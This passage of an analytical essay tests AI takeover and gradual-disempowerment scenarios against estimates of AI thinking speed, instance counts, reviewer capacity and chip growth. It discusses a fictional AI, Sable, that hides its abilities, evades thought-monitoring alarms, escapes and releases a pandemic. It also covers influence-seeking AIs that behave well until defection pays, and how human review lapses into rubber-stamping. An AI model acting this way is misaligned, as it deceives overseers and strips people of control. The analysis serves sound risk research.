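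Sable's speed of 100 words per second is only 30 times a human speed of 200 words per minute, and only 10 times Dean's baseline of 10 words per second. The 14,000 years therefore come mostly from the number of chips, and the story doesn't use the multiple of 10,000 that the book defends elsewhere. For March 2027, *AI 2027* has 200,000 instances at 30 times human speed, the same numbers as in the story, but it assumes people think three times as fast as 200 words per minute.

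Sable's chips work together more closely than separate instances do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to 200,000 brains that share memories and learning. AI in Context replaces them with many separate copies that think in ordinary tokens, and argues that a scaled-up version of current technology might be dangerous enough. That change makes the real speed more uncertain. If Sable used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, 100 tokens per second would give it an effective speed of only 0.36 to 3.6.

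Galvanic uses the run to test Sable on mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Sable could prove it but solves only a few easier problems, because a proof would attract too much attention. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and the rest to learning and improving how it thinks. If each line of thought uses one chip, the mathematics gets about 900 of the 14,000 years.

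In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a real proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). He wrote it up in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Unlike Sable, Claude had a person guiding its approach, at least until it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Alpöge put it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). An AI can therefore have much of the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable and still hand over the proof, which suggests that the danger in their story comes from what Sable wants and hides.

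The real Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, also makes Sable's deception harder to repeat. A company that ran a new model on 200,000 chips overnight and got only a few modest theorems would now have reason to ask why, though it might still conclude that the model was simply weak.

### Where Sable's three years go

After the run, Galvanic trains Sable further on its own answers. Sable has arranged its thoughts so that this training will make later instances cooperate and hide their abilities. It then escapes, gathers resources, causes a pandemic, and finally becomes superintelligent. The table gives the timeline from SuperSummary's study guide and a judgement about what sets the pace of each stage.

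| Stage | Time in the story | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight run | 16 hours | Thinking |
| Further training and release to companies | Days | Galvanic's schedule |
| Gathering money, helpers and robots | Two months | People |
| Sabotaging rival AI projects | Three months | Rivals' schedules |
| Pandemic, and robots replacing workers | About two and a half years | Disease, medicine and factories |
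| Working out how its own mind functions | Achieved after three years | Perhaps thinking |
| Developing molecular machines | About a week | Experiments |
| Multiplying those machines | As little as an hour per doubling | Physical growth |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this scenario as one possible path, not as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. So showing that one stage would take longer than they suppose does not refute their case. But any other path would also need people to act or physical processes to run, at least at the start.

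### Slowing the stories down

Sable's overnight run equals 20 days of continuous thought at human speed on each of 200,000 chips. If Sable spent the full three years thinking about its own mind at 30 times human speed, it would do 90 years of thinking at human speed. In *That Alien Message*, the thinking with the most clearly stated duration is work on a scientific problem, which takes people about a century. The table shows how long each of these would take at other speeds, with the same number of chips or people.

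| Thinking to be done | 10,000 times human speed | 100 times | 10 times | Human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's overnight run | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |
| Sable's study of its own mind | 3 days | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| The century-long problem | 4 days | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |

*That Alien Message* is much more sensitive to speed than the Sable story. Its plot takes three days of the aliens' time. At 60 billion times the aliens' speed, a century of thought takes a twentieth of a second of that time. At 10,000 times, that thinking alone would take longer than the whole plot. At 100 times, the aliens would have a year to notice that something was wrong, and at 10 times they would have a decade. The premise that the slow side has no time to react therefore fails somewhere between 10,000 and 100 times the aliens' speed.

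For Sable, a lower thinking speed mainly delays the last stages. At 10 times human speed, it would need nine years to understand its own mind. But the pandemic starts about five months after the overnight run, and two and a half years later robots and Sable's instances already do much of the work that keeps society going. People would gain about six years before superintelligence, but they would already have lost most of their ability to use that time.

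The first night is more sensitive to thinking speed. After one hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts. That hour is equivalent to 30 hours of thought at human speed, so at less than about twice human speed, the 16-hour run would end before the change was complete. Galvanic might then catch the problem in the morning, or might run Sable for longer the next time.

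Thinking speed and instance count can substitute for each other in persuading people. If a person pauses for five seconds in a conversation, an AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed could spend about 14 hours planning its next sentence. At 100 times human speed it would have about eight minutes, and at 10 times it would have 50 seconds. A fast AI could also use the pause to talk to other people, and one commenter on Critch's post suggests that it could hold thousands of conversations while giving each its full attention. Thousands of instances running at human speed could do the same. Once Galvanic has released a smaller version of Sable to the public, the AI has enough instances to do this without being fast.

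Manufacturing and construction would take about as long at any of these thinking speeds. At human speed, Sable could still direct a factory as well as a human manager, and the machines would run just as fast.

Whether people could use any extra time depends on how quickly they notice the danger. OpenAI took twelve days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. In twelve days, an AI at 10,000 times human speed could do 330 years of thinking. At 100 times it could do more than three years, and at 10 times four months, still long enough to plan carefully. The premise that an AI can out-think the people investigating it therefore holds even if its assumed speed is cut from 10,000 times human speed to 10 times. It fails at human speed, where the AI's only advantage would be that it never sleeps.

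Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time helps only if people use it to change course, for example by greatly improving internet security. In both stories, nobody suspects anything until it is too late, so more time would help mainly by making accidental discovery more likely.

### Speeding them up

Raising Sable's thinking speed from 10,000 to a million times human speed would shorten its overnight run from three minutes to two seconds, and its study of its own mind from three days to 47 minutes. Together, these changes would shorten the takeover by a little over three days, but the pandemic and the replacement of workers would still take two and a half years.

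Faster thinking does not make machines move faster. A commenter on Critch's post gives the example of a military drone that normally waits for a person's permission to fire. An AI could remove that delay, but making the drone fly 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy. The speed of light also limits communication. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to an AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed and almost 19 hours at a million times. A fast AI spread across several continents would experience long waits for messages between its parts.

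The last stage of the Sable story depends even less on thinking speed. If the molecular machines double every hour, they multiply a trillionfold in 40 hours, however fast Sable thinks. If Sable had to rely on factories that double once a year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. The time needed to build an industry therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, which only better technology can shorten.

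More speed could still shorten the story greatly if it brought that technology sooner. If its study took three days instead of three years, Sable might become superintelligent before it needed a pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow scenario, and could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, so that the story jumped straight to superintelligence.

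That shortcut works only if lack of thinking time is what holds Sable back. In SuperSummary's account, Sable is at first not intelligent enough to redesign itself while keeping its goals. If that is what holds it back, running faster might not help, as with Vinge's dog. Sable might also need more hardware, since after escaping it has 2,000 GPUs of its own, a hundredth of the number it used overnight.

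### Whether thinking can replace waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for experiments limits a fast mind. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare this limit to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse would shorten the trip only to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour. But they argue that a clever AI would also find ways to reduce the waiting. It could get more from existing data, replace slow tests with faster ones, or run many tests at once. It could also skip the tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

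According to this reply, speed matters in a range where it had seemed to make little difference. Suppose, for illustration, that an invention takes 100 week-long rounds of experiments, with a month of human thought between rounds. An AI could manage with 10 rounds if it did 100 times as much thinking before each one.

| Method | 10,000 times human speed | 100 times | 10 times | Human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
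| 100 rounds, a month of thought before each | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 rounds, 100 months of thought before each | 10 weeks | 1 year | 8.5 years | 84 years |

With 100 rounds, an AI at 10,000 times human speed finishes only a few weeks earlier than one at 100 times. If both switch to the second method, the faster AI finishes in a fifth of the time the slower one takes. It still needs ten weeks, though, and thinking even faster would save only three more days. At 10 times human speed, the extra thought takes more time than it saves.

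The main dispute is over how far thought can replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the years-long wait to test general relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919 did not hold back science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Critics doubt that three frames contain enough information, but an AI that can read the internet could look the theory up. Predicting what a new machine or material will do in practice is harder. Scientists know the physical laws that govern everyday matter, yet they still do experiments because accurate simulations of complicated systems take too much computation. A faster mind might find a better method of simulation, but it would still need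 the chips to run it.

The other historical example, the Human Genome Project, supports a more modest claim. Its leaders expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. If they had started with those methods, they might have finished several times faster, which is still far from a thousandfold gain. The improvements also took more than a decade of work at the ordinary pace.

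A discussion published by Understanding AI gives the example of a new rocket. A million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design one much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and the AIs could do little to speed up those steps. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers already adapt when tests are expensive. They put far more thought into a space probe than into software, and they fit the probe with instruments they can use for experiments they have not yet thought of.

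The probe example also shows the drawback of this approach, since a probe takes years to build and launch. To get faster tools, an AI has to make the first ones with the slow tools people already have. In *That Alien Message*, the people can work at a reasonable speed only after an alien has mixed the ingredients for their first machines, and by then most of the three days have passed.

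## Gradual loss of control as AI is adopted

In some scenarios, companies, governments and individuals gradually hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or faster than people, and eventually people can no longer take back control. This happens without any escape, attack or sudden leap in AI ability. The number of instances limits how much of the work AIs can do, and their speed affects whether people can still check decisions in time to change them.

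### How people lose the means to steer

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways this could happen. In the first, AIs become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, so its AIs might improve the figures by suppressing complaints. A company's AIs might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People fix some of these problems by choosing better measures, but in time the whole system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

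The other is that some AIs seek influence, and behave well for as long as good behaviour is the best way to get it. That stops being true once society depends on AIs so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. People could also lose control quietly, and military leaders might find out only when they give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

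Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. People influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs officials and police, who might refuse an order. If AIs did this work, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, much as some states funded by oil revenue can ignore theirs.

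When people lose influence in one area, the loss can spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying against limits on AI. If the state then supports the people who lost their jobs, they become more reliant on a state that depends less on them.

In both accounts, competition makes the process hard to stop. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't.

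### How many AI workers it takes

People stop being needed as workers only if AIs can do most of the work. Li and Bye estimate that AI agents could soon supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a hundredth as many agents, the figure would be 1.4 to 7 million. Even if all of those agents worked in the United States and matched people in quality, they would do at most 7 percent of its knowledge work. The government would still need its workers' taxes, and a strike would still hurt. *Counting AGIs* similarly argues that if human-level AI takes so much computation that only a few instances can run, the world would be virtually unchanged just after its arrival.

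That is probably right about total output, but some kinds of influence require far fewer workers. The table gives rough figures for a hundredth of Li and Bye's count, assuming each agent does the task as well as a person.

| Area | What it would take | A hundredth of the count could supply |
|---|---|---|
| US knowledge work | 100 million workers | 1.4 to 7 percent |
| Secret police for a country the size of the US | 1.9 million officers | 70 to 370 percent |
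| Drafting a country's laws and advising its leaders | Tens of thousands of staff | All of it, many times over |
| AI companions, for an hour a day each | One agent for every 24 users | 8 to 41 million users, or 460 million with a cheaper model |
| Manual work | Robots | Very little |

The figure for secret police uses East Germany's ratio of about 90,000 full-time employees to 16 million people. A government with that many AI officers would depend much less on human ones, although it would still need people or robots to make arrests.

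The economic part of the argument therefore fails with a hundredth as many instances, but the political part may still hold. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make the decisions but rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A few thousand instances could do this for a whole government. Whether officials come to rely on AIs in this way depends mainly on how much they trust the advice.

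The reason for a low instance count also matters, because it affects the price of AI work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the cost of an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for an engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. If each instance needed a hundred times as much computation, the AI's price would rise to between $100 and $1,000, and companies would have little reason to switch. At ten times as much, it would be $10 to $100, still often cheaper than the engineer. If chips were scarce instead, their owners could charge nearly as much as a person earns. The AIs would then go first to the work where they are worth most, which might well include financial trading and advice to governments.

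### When human review becomes a formality

A reviewer can keep up with a group of AIs if

n × s × q ≤ 1

Here n is the number of instances per reviewer, s is the instances' effective speed, and q is the time needed to check a piece of work, as a share of the time a person would need to do the work. The table shows the highest speed at which one reviewer, working 40 hours a week, can keep up with a single instance.

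| Time to check an hour's worth of human work | If the AI works 40 hours a week | If it works around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 times human speed | 0.5 times |
| 15 minutes | 4 times | 0.95 times |
| 6 minutes | 10 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 minute | 60 times | 14 times |

With ten instances per reviewer, all these limits fall by a factor of ten. GPT-5's effective speed of 0.36 to 3.6 times human speed is already enough to overwhelm a careful reviewer in many of these cases. Review can therefore fail at a few times human speed or less, and would often still fail if a scenario assumed AI ran at 5 times human speed instead of 50.

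Cutting the number of instances helps only if the number of reviewers stays the same. A company with a hundredth as many agents might employ a hundredth as many people to check them, leaving the number of agents per reviewer unchanged. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI companies may employ fewer human researchers as they automate, leaving fewer people to do the checking. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each, but that removing almost any one of the risk factors he lists would still leave some risk.

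Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog, at least for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses patent offices, courts and scientific journals, points out that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the amount to review can grow at a compound rate. More staff cannot help when each decision is made faster than a person can review it. If two companies' AIs agree a deal in one minute, a manager who needs ten minutes to read it cannot approve it in time, however many colleagues she has. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats the time to intervene as a separate condition of control, alongside the authority to intervene and independent outside checks.

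Companies could still insist that their AIs wait for the manager. Kulveit and colleagues quote an argument by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that competition discourages this, because automated companies will prefer to trade with other automated companies that can respond quickly. Even an AI that thinks at human speed has this advantage over a human manager, because it can respond while the manager is asleep.

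Review can become a formality well before anyone reaches these limits. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes military officers who approved an AI targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. If a proper check would have taken half an hour, twenty seconds is about a ninetieth of the time needed. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this happens because reviewers come to trust the AI too much, repeated requests for approval wear them down, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

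Slowing the AIs down would solve only part of this problem, because it would only give reviewers more time to assess the evidence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer also needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

Review is also expensive compared with the work. In Epoch AI's debugging example, a 15-minute check by an engineer would cost $12.50 to $25, more than using GPT-5 for the whole task. Dropping the check would reduce the company's total cost for the task by 56 to 96 percent, and that percentage does not depend on how many agents the company runs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also notes that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

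### Whether there is work for the agents

AI companies may have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of agents but too few customers to pay for them. Li and Bye calculate that their estimate of the number of agents implies $2.6 to $5.3 trillion in annual revenue at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for 19 to 38 percent of those agents. This shortfall would cut the number of agents in use by a factor of three to five, far less than the hundredfold cut above. Lower prices could also raise demand enough to put the remaining agents to use.

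The quality of AI work may be a tighter limit than speed or instance count. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, and running more instances would not change that.

But people may hand over decisions to an AI even if it decides slightly worse than they would. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for agents depends partly on how users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save. A busy official might accept a mediocre summary of a bill to get home on time. So although limited demand is good evidence against a rapid replacement of most workers, it is weaker evidence against a gradual loss of control over decisions.

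### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument against sudden change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the much slower adoption of those products. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could test them on real roads. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI has to learn each workplace separately.

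Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly say that this argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They also think human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, their point is that buying more Nvidia chips cannot speed up adoption. Multiplying the number or speed of instances by a hundred would therefore barely change their forecast.

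They accept that a person who has to approve every action will end up approving without checking or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight and prefer others, such as regular audits, automatic circuit breakers, strict limits on what each AI can access, and actions that people can reverse. These methods greatly reduce the burden on reviewers. If a reviewer audits one decision in a hundred, q falls a hundredfold. Someone who needs 15 minutes to check an hour's worth of work could then keep up with an AI running around the clock at 95 times human speed.

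Audits work best when an error is recognisable in a single decision. In Christiano's first story, however, every decision looks good by the available measures, and the measures themselves are wrong. Auditing more decisions against the same measures would not reveal the flaw in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to punish poor control. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which was cautious, has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a particular product than to find the cause of a car crash. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media, since no single company or AI causes it. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to act quickly may be strongest.

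The argument from slow adoption is more relevant here than to a takeover by force, because in a gradual scenario AIs gain control only as organisations adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time of much stronger AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect society to transform at a pace set mainly by human and organisational change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They want to reform the institutions that cause such delays so that people benefit sooner. Successful reforms would also leave people less time to notice problems, so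 it matters a great deal whether the new procedures keep effective checks.

Better estimates of thinking speed or instance count would not settle the dispute, since neither side relies on a particular speed or a very large number of instances. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require fast adoption, because a handover that takes 40 years has the same outcome as one that takes four if each step is hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn to control AI as they adopt it, and predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AIs what to do and checking the results.

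Much of the disagreement is about the quality of the AIs' thinking, in particular whether it will leave people with anything to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may outperform people at almost every kind of mental work, in which case a human partner would only slow it down.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the process. The objection is a little unfair to Christiano, who foresees popular movements for reform but expects them to be badly directed. Still, neither Christiano nor Kulveit and colleagues show that every such movement would fail. A larger number of instances could help people keep control,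 because 700 million jobs lost to AIs worldwide would be very hard to ignore, while few voters might notice the loss of 7 million.

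## Whether an error in the conversion changes the outcome or only the date

If a forecast's instance count turns out to be ten times too high, its defenders can reply that the forecast is only early. AI companies keep adding chips, so a stock that can run a tenth of the instances a scenario needs today will run enough of them later. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, an error of a factor k delays the scenario by

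delay in years = log k / log g

The table applies this formula to four measured rates.

| Measure | Change per year | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| New capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Capacity for agent work, over one year | 4.6 times | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
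| Price of a fixed level of AI performance, since 2023 | falls 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |

Epoch AI fitted the first rate to quarterly chip sales up to 2025. The 90 percent interval is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, so a tenfold error moves the date by 1.6 to 2.3 years. The fitted rate includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slower rate is probably a better guide to the next few years.

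Capacity for agent work grew faster because the index behind that figure also counts memory and the connections between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Both have improved especially quickly in newer chips. If that extra improvement stopped, capacity for agent work would grow only as fast as computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year, and a tenfold error would mean a delay of 2.4 years.

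The price figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Stewart reports that the price fell by about 47 percent per quarter, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so a tenfold error equals 1 to 1.4 years of falling prices. Epoch AI earlier estimated a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

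Multiplying these rates together would be a mistake. *The Price of Progress* attributes the falling price to better hardware, better algorithms and market forces, and better hardware also accounts for part of the growth in capacity. Multiplying 3.3 by 13 therefore counts the better chips twice, and it treats a cut in a company's profit margin as new capacity. The result, 43-fold growth a year, would shrink a thousandfold error to a delay of less than two years. The price row assumes a fixed budget, so a forecaster who wants to allow for a growing budget should combine it with growth in spending, not growth in chips.

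### Which errors growth can correct

The right rate depends on whether a scenario needs a fixed level of ability or the best AI available. Karnofsky's scenario needs AIs that can do the work of a skilled person. Once such an AI exists, the price of running it should keep falling, so a thousandfold error might shift the date by less than three years. In *AI 2027*, the AIs win because they think better than people and the older models that monitor them. A company in that scenario keeps switching to its newest model, so much of the gain in efficiency goes into better thinking instead of more instances, and growth in capacity is the safer rate to use.

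None of the four rates measures the speed of a single instance. Erdil calculates that better Nvidia chips raised the top speed of one model by about 45 percent between 2017 and 2022. At that pace, chips alone would take about 30 years to make up for a tenfold shortfall in speed. Smaller models can make up for it much sooner, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did a year after GPT-4, but again only for abilities that larger models already have.

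Growth also does little for a scenario that needs hostile AIs to outnumber loyal ones, because giving everyone more chips doesn't change the ratio. But AIs that are too few to outnumber people now may do so later, since the human population barely changes in five years.

### When a delay changes the outcome

A delay matters most when the AIs have to reach some number of instances by a deadline, such as the arrival of a rival's AI. The table shows how much capacity grows, or how much the price falls, during leads of different lengths. If the error in the conversion is larger than that change, the delay would be longer than the lead.

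| Lead | Computing capacity | Capacity for agent work | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (over the Chinese rival in *AI 2027*) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months (closed models over open ones) | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 months (closed models over open ones in cyber skills) | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found the four-month lead, which Stewart reported in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lead of six to seven months for cyber skills in October. None of these leads is long enough to make up for a tenfold error.

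Defenders can point out that the rival would face the same shortage, because its instances need just as much computation, so the leader might still be the first to run enough of them. But by then the rival would have had a model of similar quality for a year or more, and could have used it to find security flaws or monitor other AIs. Several other AIs might then help or oppose the one acting against people, whereas the original scenario had only that one. That could still end in takeover, but the original argument would no longer be enough to show it.

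AIs attempting a takeover would also have to act before defences and rules improve. OpenAI, for example, tightened its monitoring after the July attack on Hugging Face. If instances stay scarce for longer than forecast, more of the early attempts will be small enough to learn from. Governments would also have time to restrict chip sales, which would slow the growth that the defence relies on. But companies might spend the same two years giving AIs more access and responsibility, so whether a delay helps depends on whether defences and rules improve faster than AIs gain that access and responsibility.

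The end of a training run provides a shorter opportunity, because the chips that trained the model are briefly free to run it. If they can run only a tenth of the instances a scenario needs, the AIs cannot wait, because the company will soon use the chips for something else. In Dean's forecast, the leading company trains one model on about 650,000 H100-equivalents until February 2026 and the next on about 1.9 million until March 2027. The second run would free enough chips for three times as many instances if each needed the same computation, but only about 1.3 times as many if the model grew in proportion to its training data. At these rates, making up a tenfold shortage would take three to nine more runs, at roughly one a year.

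A gradual handover of decisions to AI has no comparable deadline. For that kind of scenario, "only early" is often a fair reply.

### If growth slows

The calculation also assumes that capacity keeps growing at the same rate. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

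Suppose spending on chips stopped growing just after a year in which the world's stock of them had tripled. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that continued and no old chips wore out, the stock would take more than five years to grow tenfold and about 22 years to grow a thousandfold. It would then be hard to say that a thousandfold error changes only the date.

A leading company can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025, so taking a larger share could increase the number it uses by a factor of at most 7 to 10. After that, it could grow only as fast as the industry.

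So far there is little sign of a halt. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

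### If the newest models cost more to run

Demand can absorb new capacity even when the supply of chips grows quickly. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to grow about tenfold, so supply would fall behind by a factor of three each year. They expect this to make tokens from large models more expensive, while everyday users switch to smaller models that keep improving. The demand estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of today's tokens come from large models.

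There were signs of an AI chip shortage by May 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy times. A shortage would be a problem for rogue AIs that have to rent chips, since they would be bidding against companies with profitable uses for them. It matters less for AIs inside a developer, because the developer can reserve chips for its own research, although each reserved chip costs more in lost sales. Strong demand supports the gradual loss of control scenario, because it means people are handing over more work to AI.

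The newest models may also need more computation for each task. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of this, but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the extra cost may not last. *The Price of Progress* similarly finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, even though the price of reaching each level of performance then drops.

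Both sides can be right, because they describe different moments. An ability may be very expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later. For example, if capacity for agent work still grew 4.6-fold a year but the computation the newest model needed for an hour's work doubled every year, the number of human-equivalent workers running on the newest models would grow only 2.3-fold a year. A tenfold error would then delay the date by 2.8 years instead of 1.5. If the computation per hour of work also grew 4.6-fold a year, the number of workers would stay flat and never catch up with the forecast. Ord's argument is therefore most damaging to scenarios in which the AIs must act soon after they become capable enough.

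### Checking *AI 2027*'s chips against events

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, so its first two years can now be compared with data. He used OpenAI as his example of the leading company. The end-of-2025 figures in the last column come from Epoch AI, including its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 figures are extrapolations, assuming that the world's stock grows 2.6-fold during the year, as in Li's data, and that OpenAI's grows fourfold, as Epoch AI expected in May.

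| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's data, or extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9 percent | 10 to 15 percent |
| Leading company's chips, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| World, end of 2026 | 40 million | 52 million sold, 31 to 42 million running |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2026 | 14 percent | 17 to 22 percent |
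| Leading company's chips, 2026 average | 4 million | 3.8 million |

The forecast has held up well. Its figure for the leading company in late 2025 is about 7 percent below Epoch AI's median, a gap of less than a month of growth at OpenAI's pace. If the true figure were at either end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval (1.25 to 2.19 million), the forecast would still be less than three months off. For the world's stock of chips at the end of 2026, the difference is also about three months at most, whether one counts all chips sold or only those running.

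Some of this accuracy is luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. Dean put the world's stock at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply a little under 7 million. He then expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, between 81 and 108 million will be running at the end of 2027, compared with Dean's figure of 100 million.

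Dean's estimates of how the leading company would use its chips were less accurate. He expected about 30 percent of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, but at OpenAI the real figure was roughly half. He had described that part of the forecast as a best guess.

The comparison tests only the supply of chips, the easiest step to measure, and cannot show how many minds those chips can run. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the number of workers that OpenAI's chips could match in 2025 spans a factor of 750, which equals about five and a half years of growth in the world's computing capacity.
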